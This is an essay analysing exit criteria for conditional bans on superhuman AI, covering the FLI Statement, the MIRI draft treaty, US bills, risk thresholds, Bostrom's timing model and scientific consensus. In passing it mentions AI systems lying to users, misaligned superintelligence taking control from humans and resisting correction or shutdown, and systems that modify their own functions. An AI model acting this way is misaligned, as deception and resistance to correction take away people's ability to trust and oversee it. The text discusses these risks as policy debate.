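# Exit criteria for lifting a ban on superhuman AI development

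## What a conditional ban is and how current proposals would end it

A conditional ban on superhuman AI forbids anyone to build AI systems above a certain level of ability until stated conditions hold. These conditions are exit criteria, and meeting them would justify lifting all or part of the ban. Between 2023 and 2026, proposals to halt AI development moved from open letters to a draft treaty and legislative bills. These proposals deal mostly with how to impose a ban and detect violations. The most detailed one lists the conditions for lifting the ban in a single paragraph of its main text.

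Proposed bans usually target superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Most of the proposals are motivated by fears about alignment, which means an AI system reliably pursuing the goals its developers or users intend. Developers create modern systems through an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can set those weights by hand to install a chosen goal, or say with certainty how the system will act in situations unlike its training. A system can therefore end up with goals that nobody chose. If its abilities also far exceed human ones, it could permanently take control away from people, and Scher and colleagues think human extinction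 would plausibly follow. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that AI developers are not on track to solve the problem in time.

A human-level cap forbids AI systems that are clearly more capable than skilled humans across most cognitive work. It is broader than a ban on superintelligence alone, since a system could be well above human level without outclassing people at everything.

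Proposals put the line in different places. The MIRI draft sets it below human level, to stop development before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research and so speed progress toward superintelligence. It limits training computation rather than ability, because no one can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous capabilities. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

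A fixed limit on computation allows more capable AI over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 243 (3⁵) times as much computation today, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The cap would have loosened without anyone deciding that an exit criterion had been met. Their proposal would restrict research into algorithms for this reason, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

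### Timed pauses, conditional bans and permanent bans

A timed pause ends on a set date. The best-known proposal for one came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the company OpenAI, for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an American bill, still quotes those terms in its findings. The laboratories did not pause. Six months was only a minimum, and the letter gave no procedure for deciding whether to continue the pause after that.

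A timed pause is easier to agree to because everyone can see when it is over, but it ends on that date whether or not anyone has solved alignment. Scher and colleagues grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. But experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so nobody can say whether five years would be enough. Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement that can run for decades, since world leaders could still decide later that a shorter halt is enough.

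A conditional ban ends when an exit criterion is met rather than on a set date. It is meant to last exactly as long as the danger does. It needs a test and an assessor, the person or body that judges whether the test has been passed. Any assessor can mistakenly end the ban while the danger remains (premature lifting) or keep it after the danger has gone (needless delay). A timed pause carries both risks too, but nobody has to answer for them because the end date was fixed in advance.

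A permanent ban has no exit criterion, meaning no stated condition that would justify repealing it. In domestic law such a ban may still end, because a later legislature can repeal almost any statute. But supporters and opponents of repeal will have no agreed question to argue about.

A ban can be lifted in stages. A relaxation condition is an exit criterion that loosens the limit by one step, for example by raising MIRI's 10²⁴ limit to 10²⁵. A termination condition ends the whole agreement. In a withdrawal, one party leaves, whether or not the agreement has achieved its purpose. If a state withdraws because it distrusts its partners, its withdrawal is not evidence about whether superintelligence is safe.

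Summaries of these proposals often confuse necessary and sufficient conditions for ending the ban. "Not before the methods work" states a necessary condition. The ban must stay in place until the methods work, and even then those who want to lift it must make a case for doing so. "As soon as the methods work" states a sufficient condition, so working methods are enough to end the ban, and anyone who wants to keep it needs a new reason and probably a new law.

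### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, FLI released the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the development "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). FLI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

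The words "not lifted before" make both conditions necessary but not sufficient, even together. A government could keep the prohibition for some further reason after scientists agree and the public approves, and still comply with the Statement. FLI's announcement is less clear about this. Hardin, who wrote it, describes a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in", which many readers will take to mean that the prohibition ends once both conditions are met.

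Hardin's paraphrase also changes the criterion, because a technology being safe is different from scientists broadly agreeing that it is safe. Scientists might agree and be wrong, or they might remain divided over a sound method. Consensus has the practical advantage that an outsider can observe it.

Because the Statement says "will be done", its condition is unmet if scientists agree that superintelligence *could* be built safely, given a careful developer and enough time, but expect the actual developers to cut corners. The condition therefore covers the conduct of laboratories and the quality of their supervision as well as the state of alignment research. The word "controllably" adds another requirement. If scientists expected a superintelligence to treat people well, but nobody could correct it or switch it off, it might be called safe but would be hard to call controllable, and a developer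 who proposed to build it would fail the test.

The Statement is a single sentence that had to attract signatories as varied as Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry, so it settles few details. It leaves open who would assess whether its conditions are met, how broad the consensus and how strong the approval must be, and which public has to approve. Its signatories also disagree about what kind of rule it proposes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in the announcement that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He takes it as a demand for adequate safety measures, like those that other dangerous technologies already face. On that reading, the Statement's main purpose is to set the exit criteria, and the prohibition applies to developers who have not met them.

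### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues quote the Statement and present their November 2025 draft agreement as an example of how such a prohibition could work in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, restricts research aimed at superintelligence, and tracks AI chips so that each side can check on the other. The agreement would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting its restrictions.

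One condition is a strong field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving alignment-related problems. This is the only one of the four with a minimum duration, so a sudden breakthrough would not satisfy it, however convincing. Another is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. This is narrower than the consensus in the Statement because it concerns the methods and not the people who will use them. The remaining two conditions address those people. They require strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and the creation of a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution.

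The monitored project is an odd exit criterion because it describes the regime that would follow the ban. If it were the only route past the limit, lifting the ban would change very little for nearly every company and country. They would still be unable to build superintelligence, while an international project built it under supervision. The authors do not propose a return to open competition among laboratories.

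They leave the exact details open to debate and write only that the conditions "may include" these four, so strictly none of them is necessary and the set is not sufficient. World leaders may also require, for example, that someone first solve or mitigate unemployment, the concentration of power or geopolitical instability.

The treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows more clearly how the agreement would end in law. Under its *Article XV*, the treaty has unlimited duration. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a very similar clause with three months' notice, but the AI treaty places much heavier obligations on a departing state. During the twelve months, the state must help the treaty's agency certify that it will be unable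 to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to approved control or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, the other parties may still take "Protective Actions" against it on credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

A state that leaves this treaty still cannot escape the ban, because it loses the hardware it would need to develop superhuman AI. If a government comes to believe that alignment is solved but its partners do not, its only lawful course is to persuade them. This closes off the easiest route to lifting the ban prematurely, but it also means that one stubborn great power could needlessly delay everyone.

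The commentary on *Article XV* describes how treaties of unlimited duration end in practice. A 1994 agreement replaced the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, absorbing its rules and creating the World Trade Organization. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, citing Russian non-compliance, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty either. Nobody certified in either case that the treaty had achieved its purpose. Scher and colleagues expect similar pressure on their own agreement, writing that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Fear of a rival would drive such an exit, which could happen before alignment is solved.

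The draft arguably has no exit plan. It lists what the conditions might include, in a paragraph that disclaims the details. The companion treaty has unlimited duration, and its closing article contains no termination condition. Nobody has said how many years make a record "years-long", which alignment problems count, or what an assessor should do if only three of the four conditions hold. States that accepted these terms would give up a very valuable technology and have to trust their partners to let them resume developing it someday.

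The authors could reply that the draft lets the parties change its rules. The parties can modify the computation thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and an executive council, at first only the United States and China, governs it. The authors deliberately keep the number of parties who must agree to a change small so that the agreement stays flexible. They could also argue that precise criteria would be premature, because nobody knows what a solution to alignment will look like and a test fixed in 2025 might measure the wrong thing.

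This reply answers half the objection, because it shows that the ban can end and who would decide, but not on what evidence. Without a stated criterion, outsiders cannot tell whether the council has raised the threshold for good or bad reasons. The point about prematurity is a good reason to leave the technical details open, but not to leave open questions such as whether all four conditions must hold, which could have been settled without knowing anything more about alignment.

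### The American and British bills

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress. The bill combines a permanent ban with a conditional one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' one-page summary, states that no person or entity may develop or deploy superintelligence, and it includes no condition for lifting that ban. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary gives no numerical threshold for "advanced".

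The pause can end once a department exists and has published its rules, regardless of the state of alignment research. This criterion is unusually easy to check, since anyone can see whether rules are in force. It also lets the department largely control when the pause ends, because it could write thin rules quickly or keep drafting for years.

As in the MIRI draft, supervision would follow the pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans to the department before they start work and get its final approval before public deployment. Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Those prohibitions could apply to systems well below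 human level. Scher and colleagues observed in 2025 that models already lied to their users, so a strict reading of "deceive humans" might cover systems that millions of people use. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

The sponsors' descriptions differ on where the permanent ban begins. In the one-page summary, it covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, it covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The summary's wording would permanently forbid human-level AI, while the release's wording comes close to permanently capping AI at human level.

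Both descriptions also have an alternative test, which covers any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the government. A perfectly aligned superintelligence would remain illegal under this test because it would still be able to overthrow a government, even if it never would. No discovery about alignment could change that, whereas under the Statement or the MIRI draft such a discovery would be the most important evidence for lifting the ban.

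The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes it as still in committee. Its sponsors want Democrats to make it a top priority if they win back both chambers in the November midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom also has a bill to ban superintelligence.

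### Whether the limit should ever end

Some objections to superintelligence could support a ban without exit criteria. Sanders asks whether people really want a superintelligence that could act independently of human control once it is smarter than human beings. He takes the answer to be no, and if greater intelligence inherently brings that independence, the answer will still be no in fifty years. The actor Stephen Fry makes that connection explicit in FLI's announcement, where he says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls building it immoral and completely unnecessary as well as dangerous.

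Fry and Moore both signed the conditional Statement. They could do so consistently, since someone who thinks a condition can never be met can still promise to wait for it. But this means the Statement's supporters include people whom no evidence would persuade to lift the ban. If superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, scientists can never correctly agree that it will be built controllably, and if building it is immoral, their agreement is irrelevant.

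Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists to sign, says that "to safely advance toward superintelligence", researchers must work out how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. He and Fry disagree about whether that problem has a solution. Fry's argument from definition does not settle it, because being smarter than someone does not by definition mean having goals opposed to theirs or resisting correction. Whether people can build a system that is much smarter than they are and still accepts correction is an open technical question.

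A better argument for permanence is that people might give up little. Several signatories hold that controllable tools built for particular problems in health, energy and education could deliver most of what anyone wants from AI. If so, even a modest remaining risk would outweigh the extra benefit of lifting the ban. But if some great benefits need general systems above the cap, a permanent ban would give those up forever, while a conditional ban would only postpone them. While a ban is in force, people will learn how much narrow tools can do, which seems to me a reason to keep the question open in the statute.

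Support for a permanent ban can be provisional. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders bill in a personal capacity, told the press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". That is a good argument for a long ban, but it doesn't address whether the ban should be permanent.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) seems better read as supporting a provisional ban than a permanent one, though some writers cite it for the latter. Its subtitle, about closing the gates to superintelligence and to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI at human level in every cognitive domain), sounds final, but Scher and colleagues list it among proposals to prevent the creation of superintelligence "before we are ready". Aguirre is also the co-founder and executive director of FLI, whose Statement has conditions for lifting the prohibition.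 In the announcement of the Statement, he complains that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether this is acceptable, an objection that asking could in principle resolve.

### How the reasons for a ban determine its exit criteria

Another Sanders bill shows most clearly how exit criteria follow from the reasons for a ban. In March 2026 he introduced a moratorium on building new data centers that would last "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill's findings, in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, include a prediction by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The labor protections required to end the moratorium correspond to this concern. According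 to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the legislation must also include federal safety reviews of AI, economic protections, rights of approval for local communities, and safeguards for the environment and utilities, so no alignment research result would end the moratorium by itself.

The same holds for bans on superintelligence. If the reason for the ban is misalignment, it should end on evidence that developers can make very capable systems pursue intended goals reliably. If the reason is misuse, that evidence helps little, because a system that does what its user intends will do so for a terrorist too. It then matters who can get access to the system and whether thieves can copy it. The two reasons call for different tests by different experts, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues list controls on misuse as a separate condition.

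Concern about concentrated power can conflict with a criterion that lifts the ban once alignment is solved. Scher and colleagues warn that an *aligned* superintelligence might give whoever controls it unrivalled economic and military power, and that on the present course one to ten people might have that control. Until alignment is solved, a would-be autocrat has a selfish reason to hold back, because the AI might turn on its owner too, but a solution removes that reason. Someone who supports the ban because of concentrated power could therefore treat the announcement that alignment is solved as grounds to keep the ban until institutions can hold the owner to account.

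Unemployment is a different case because a human-level cap may not prevent it. An employer can replace an accountant with a system that is about as good and cheaper, and the cap permits such a system. Jobs may therefore disappear while the ban is still in force. If that happens, protecting employment will no longer be a reason to keep the cap, but it will be a reason for other policies, such as limits on deployment or support for displaced workers. Including "mitigate unemployment" in the exit criteria would then keep the cap in place because of a harm it had not prevented.

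Some people also worry that advanced AI systems could suffer, or could have interests that deserve moral weight. Evidence that a system reliably obeys doesn't show whether it can be harmed. A ban motivated by this worry would end once there was a credible account of which systems have morally relevant experiences, or protections for those that might. Verified alignment could make the worry worse, because on some views it seems wrong to train a being that has its own interests never to act on them against its owner's wishes.

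These differences become apparent only when people try to end a ban. Scher and colleagues count it in their agreement's favour that people may support a halt even if misalignment does not concern them, and they are right that this makes the coalition larger. But a larger coalition can also make the ban harder to end. Each part can ask for its own criterion, and if every criterion is necessary, the ban ends only when all of them are met. Suppose there are four independent criteria, each with an 80 per cent chance of being met by a given year. The chance that all four are met by then is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Each added condition can make the ban last longer, so a drafter who adds one to please an ally should be able to say which danger it covers.

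The Statement deals with this by leaving the other reasons for a ban to the public. Hardin's announcement mentions economic displacement, lost liberties, human dignity and national security alongside extinction, but scientists have to agree only about safety and control. Someone who cares most about jobs or dignity can withhold approval until those concerns are addressed. The Statement therefore doesn't need a criterion for each concern, but nobody can say in advance what would win public approval.

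One way to check a proposed criterion is to suppose it has been met and ask whether the original reason for the ban still stands. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill does well on this check if its purpose is to end a period without federal oversight, because the new department's rules would provide that oversight. It does badly if its purpose is to guard against misaligned AI, since a department can publish rules while alignment remains unsolved. The sponsors can accept this weakness only because the permanent ban stays in force after the pause ends, so much depends on whether regulators can distinguish advanced AI from superintelligence.

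## How much risk may remain when the ban is lifted

Neither the Statement on Superintelligence nor the MIRI draft sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Read strictly, either could make the ban permanent, since nobody will bring the probability of catastrophe to zero. Scher and colleagues do call a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry and others take stringent precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would cause millions of times fewer deaths.

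An assessor could apply either an absolute threshold, under which the ban ends once the probability of catastrophe falls below a fixed level, or a marginal rule, under which it ends once the downsides of waiting another year would outweigh the reduction in risk.

### Thresholds in nuclear and industrial safety

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. It regards an annual risk of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, which comes to about 1 in 2 million a year.

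These are yearly risks to one person, whereas lifting the ban is closer to a single risk imposed on everyone at once. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent, each person faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, the same as ten years at HSE's limit for the public. By that measure, a threshold of 0.1 per cent looks roughly in line with industrial practice.

But regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths is about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never intended its figure for accidents of that size, and nobody could demonstrate so low a probability for a new technology. Still, HSE's figures support limits that differ by a factor of 80 million, depending on whether one starts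 from one person's risk of death or from accidents that kill many. Industrial precedent shows that 10 per cent is far too high, but it doesn't settle what the limit should be.

### The marginal rule

Let p(t) be the probability that lifting the ban after t years leads to catastrophe, and let c be the cost of each year of waiting. Both must be in the same units, so a cost of 0.5 per cent means that a year's delay is as bad as a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total expected loss from lifting after t years is p(t) + ct, and it is smallest when

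−p′(t) = c

where −p′(t) is the speed at which the risk is falling. Until then, another year removes more risk than it costs.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every five years, while waiting causes a loss of 0.5 per cent a year. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 0.139 (ln 2 ÷ 5) times its current level. The rule is to lift the ban when this rate has dropped to the 0.5 per cent a year lost by waiting, which happens after about 12 years, when the risk is 3.6 per cent.

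| When the ban ends | Years of waiting | Risk at lifting | Cost of waiting | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Marginal rule | 12.4 | 3.6% | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| Threshold of 1% | 21.6 | 1% | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Threshold of 0.1% | 38.2 | 0.1% | 19.1% | 19.2% |

On these numbers, a threshold of 0.1 per cent is barely better than no ban. It keeps the ban for 26 years longer than the marginal rule, which lowers risk by 3.5 percentage points but loses 13 points through the delay.

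That verdict depends heavily on c, the annual loss from waiting. If c is 0.05 per cent, the ban lasts 29 years under the marginal rule and ends at a risk of 0.36 per cent. If c is 0.014 per cent, the marginal rule and the 0.1 per cent threshold give the same date for lifting the ban. Anyone who proposes a threshold is therefore implicitly assuming a value for c.

The marginal rule can also end the ban because research is failing. If the risk halved only every fifty years, the first year of research would reduce it by less than 0.3 percentage points, and the rule would lift the ban immediately, with the risk still at 20 per cent. A 0.1 per cent threshold would keep the ban in place for about 380 years.

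The formula also assumes that progress slows smoothly. If researchers have a bad year just before a breakthrough, an assessor who looks only one year ahead will lift the ban too soon. The comparison therefore has to cover every later date.

### Bostrom's timing model

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out when waiting stops being worthwhile. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

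His basic model counts only the expected years of life of people who are already alive. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average, which he represents as a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. If the launch succeeds, everyone permanently gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more expected years as long as the risk of failure is below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 33 per cent.

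Bostrom then lets the launch date vary and assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a constant fraction each year. Rearranged, his condition for the best date is

−p′(t) = m₀(1 − p(t)) − m₁

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch (2.5 per cent) and m₁ the chance after a successful one (0.07 per cent). This is the marginal rule with a particular value for c. A year's delay costs people the chance of dying in that year, scaled down by the chance that the launch would have failed anyway, less the small risk that remains after success. With the 20 per cent risk that halves every five years, c comes to about 2 per cent a year at the best date. People would wait only about two years and launch at a risk of 15 per cent.

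The best delay in the model is usually short. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent of its value each year, the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls at the same rate, the best delay is 9.4 years, but if it falls by only 1 per cent of its value each year, the best delay is zero. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly but still usefully. Fast research needs little time, and waiting achieves little if research barely reduces the risk.

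These results depend on the assumption that a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life. The years before launch count for little by comparison, so the best delay depends on whether people are more likely to die waiting or to die in the launch. Discounting future life by 3 per cent a year raises the best delay in the last case from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero.

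Bostrom also tried a version with discounting, a better life and mild aversion to risk. No single threshold could reproduce its results, because the risk at the best launch date depends on how fast research reduces it. When the starting risk is 80 per cent or more, the risk at that date is about 4 per cent if research halves the risk every year, 21 per cent if it removes a tenth every year, and 71 per cent if it removes a thousandth.

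Waiting also harms some people more than others. In the basic model, when the risk halves every five years, someone with ten years left to live would launch at once, and would do so at any risk up to 42 per cent. Someone with sixty years left would wait nearly five years, until the risk had fallen to about 10 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include many old and sick people, would usually favour an earlier launch.

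In a more elaborate version, safety research speeds up once researchers have an AGI-level system to study. Bostrom supposes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for another year, before progress slows sharply. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until this slowdown. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it.

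If he is right, a human-level cap would keep researchers in the period of slow progress, because the system they most need to study would be illegal. But those rates are his assumptions. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at levels of ability where humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, building the system in order to study it is itself dangerous, and researchers may never get the productive year of study.

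Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. A badly run pause could make things worse. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during a halt, AI might advance suddenly when it ended, and the risk p(t) could rise with time. Neither rule should rest on the assumption that risk will fall.

### Future generations

This calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, which is its most important omission. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom also leaves out what living people want for the future and whether they consent to the gamble. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his objection doesn't depend on the guess. Bostrom notes that his p could equally stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. His model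 therefore treats a 15 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 15 per cent of people, and omits whatever reasons people have for thinking extinction is worse.

People who would give up a small part of their life expectancy for later generations would accept a much longer delay. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its basic model with a sacrifice of 10 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch drops from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent, and people can still expect to live 1,008 years.

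Bostrom replies that he sees the existing-people view as one component of a more plausible view, not the whole truth, and wants to know what it implies. He adds that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Another commenter answers that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, since governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

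Bostrom's reply is a fair defence of a philosophy paper, but an assessor deciding on a real ban has to consider the other components now. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk and future generations count. On that view, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, permanently ruins humanity's prospects in the meantime. If that chance is 0.01 per cent a year and the risk from AI halves every five years, the marginal rule would keep the ban for about 41 years and lift it when the AI risk had fallen to 0.07 per cent. Bostrom's basic model gave two years and 15 per cent from the same assumptions about AI.

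### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves and from thousands of reactor-years of operation. Nobody has comparable records for superintelligence, and experts' estimates of the risk differ enormously. Commenters on Bostrom's paper complained that it extracts precise dates from invented inputs. Several called the 1,400-year lifespan arbitrary, and Bostrom agrees that he picked it somewhat arbitrarily. He says his fuller models would not always favour an immediate launch even if people could live for a billion years, and he advises readers to focus on the general patterns the models show rather than the exact numbers.

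Using either rule to end a ban requires a numerical estimate of the risk. The marginal rule also requires an assessor to estimate how fast the risk is falling, and to measure the value of the medical advances delayed by the ban on the same scale as the harm from a catastrophe.

The marginal rule also leaves less room for error than a strict threshold. Suppose that the assessor in the original example, where the loss from waiting is 0.5 per cent a year, estimates the risk at a third of its true level. Under the marginal rule the ban ends after about four years, with the true risk at 10.8 per cent. Under a 0.1 per cent threshold it ends after 30 years, with the true risk at 0.3 per cent. The strict threshold gives some protection against bad estimates, but it wastes years if the estimates are good.

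### The burden of proof

Under an absolute threshold, whoever wants to lift the ban must show that the risk is below the limit, and the ban stays if the evidence is missing or ambiguous. The marginal rule instead requires whoever wants to keep the ban to show that another year will remove more risk than it adds, which is difficult because it is hard to prove that research will succeed before anyone has done it.

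In one of Bostrom's models, the decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is, so gives equal weight to seven starting risks between 1 and 99 per cent. Bostrom assumes that safety work then lowers the risk on a fixed schedule. Even without test results, the best policy in this model is to launch between four months and 6.3 years after the system becomes available, at an average risk of between 4 and 23 per cent. With the same lack of evidence, an assessor who accepted a risk of at most 0.1 per cent would keep the ban.

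British safety law combines the two standards. An employer must reduce any risk above the intolerable level, whatever the cost. Below that level, the employer must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the safety they add, and the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires the employer to prove that this point has been reached. A conditional ban could work the same way. It could not be lifted while the risk was above a fixed ceiling. Below the ceiling, those who want to lift the ban would have to prove that the losses from another year of delay grossly exceed the benefit. If "grossly" means tenfold, the ban in the example would last 29 years instead of 12 and end at a risk of 0.36 per cent. This seems better than either rule alone, because it takes account of the losses from delay but favours caution when the evidence is in doubt.

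### Irreversible errors and costly delays

The argument for placing the burden of proof on those who want to lift the ban is that lifting it too early may leave nobody to correct the mistake, whereas an unnecessary delay can end as soon as someone notices it. If an assessor realises in year 15 that the ban should have ended in year 12, the mistake has delayed the benefits of superhuman AI by three years.

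Delay is also irreversible for everyone who dies during it, as Bostrom would say, so c should not be close to zero. But the loss from a mistaken delay grows with its length, while extinction destroys everything at once, including any later chance to do better.

Even without that difference, lifting the ban too early adds more to the total loss in the example than lifting it too late. If the assessor thinks the risk is a third of its true level, the marginal rule ends the ban about eight years early and adds 3.3 percentage points to the loss. If the assessor thinks it is three times its true level, the ban ends eight years late and the loss rises by 1.6 points.

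Waiting also gives people time to learn. Suppose that a 3.6 per cent risk reflects doubt about whether an alignment method has a fatal flaw, and that a one-year study would have a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The study would remove 1.8 percentage points of risk, over three times the reduction needed to justify a year's delay, even if nobody improved the method. Bostrom finds a similar effect when he adds safety tests to his model. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the delay by two years because good results let people launch sooner.

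The asymmetry has limits, because a war or an engineered pandemic could do permanent damage while the ban delays a technology that might have prevented it. Bostrom also warns that a tightly enforced global ban could become permanent. The yearly chance of either outcome belongs in c, and an assessor who leaves it out will keep the ban too long.

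## Scientific consensus as a criterion

The Statement on Superintelligence and the MIRI draft both include scientific consensus among their conditions for lifting a ban. Scientists' agreement that superintelligence would be safe is good evidence only if it is based on what they know.

A scientific consensus is a position that a research community accepts as a group and works from, with little dissent. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), holds that this position need not match what each member privately believes. The members agree to let a claim stand as the group's view, as a committee does when it adopts a policy. A consensus also doesn't require everyone to agree. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but research, treatment and teaching are all based on the view that it does.

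A majority opinion is only a count of individual beliefs. If 51 per cent of researchers in a field think an alignment method works, the question is still open.

An official panel can announce a consensus that its members do not share. Miller gives the example of a 1956 report on the biological effects of atomic radiation that leading geneticists wrote for the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists disagreed seriously about which doses were safe, but they hid their disagreement because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on radiation safety and believed that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

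The absence of published dissent is even weaker evidence, because critics may lack money or access to the systems they would need to test. The MIRI draft would restrict some AI research, so under a similar ban, a lack of reported flaws in a method might only mean that few people were allowed to look for them.

### When agreement indicates knowledge

Miller tests a consensus by asking whether knowledge best explains the agreement. Scientists might also agree by luck, because they share a bias, or because agreeing in public serves their interests. He thinks knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions, each a matter of degree, are met: the scientists share standards of evidence and basic concepts, varied lines of evidence point the same way, and the group is socially diverse.

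Agreement among researchers that an alignment method works is more convincing when it rests on several kinds of evidence and includes people with different interests. If all the evidence comes from one kind of behavioural test, a single flaw in the test could have misled all the researchers. Their agreement would be harder to explain away if theory and inspection of the system's internal computations supported the same conclusion. Similarly, commercial interest could explain agreement among the employees of AI companies, but not agreement that also included academic critics and scientists from rival countries.

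Vickers (2022) proposes in *What is future-proof science?* that science has settled a claim for good if at least 95 per cent of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. He says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. *Second Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* explains that he counts opinions because the direct evidence for a big scientific claim is too vast and specialised for any one scientist to master.

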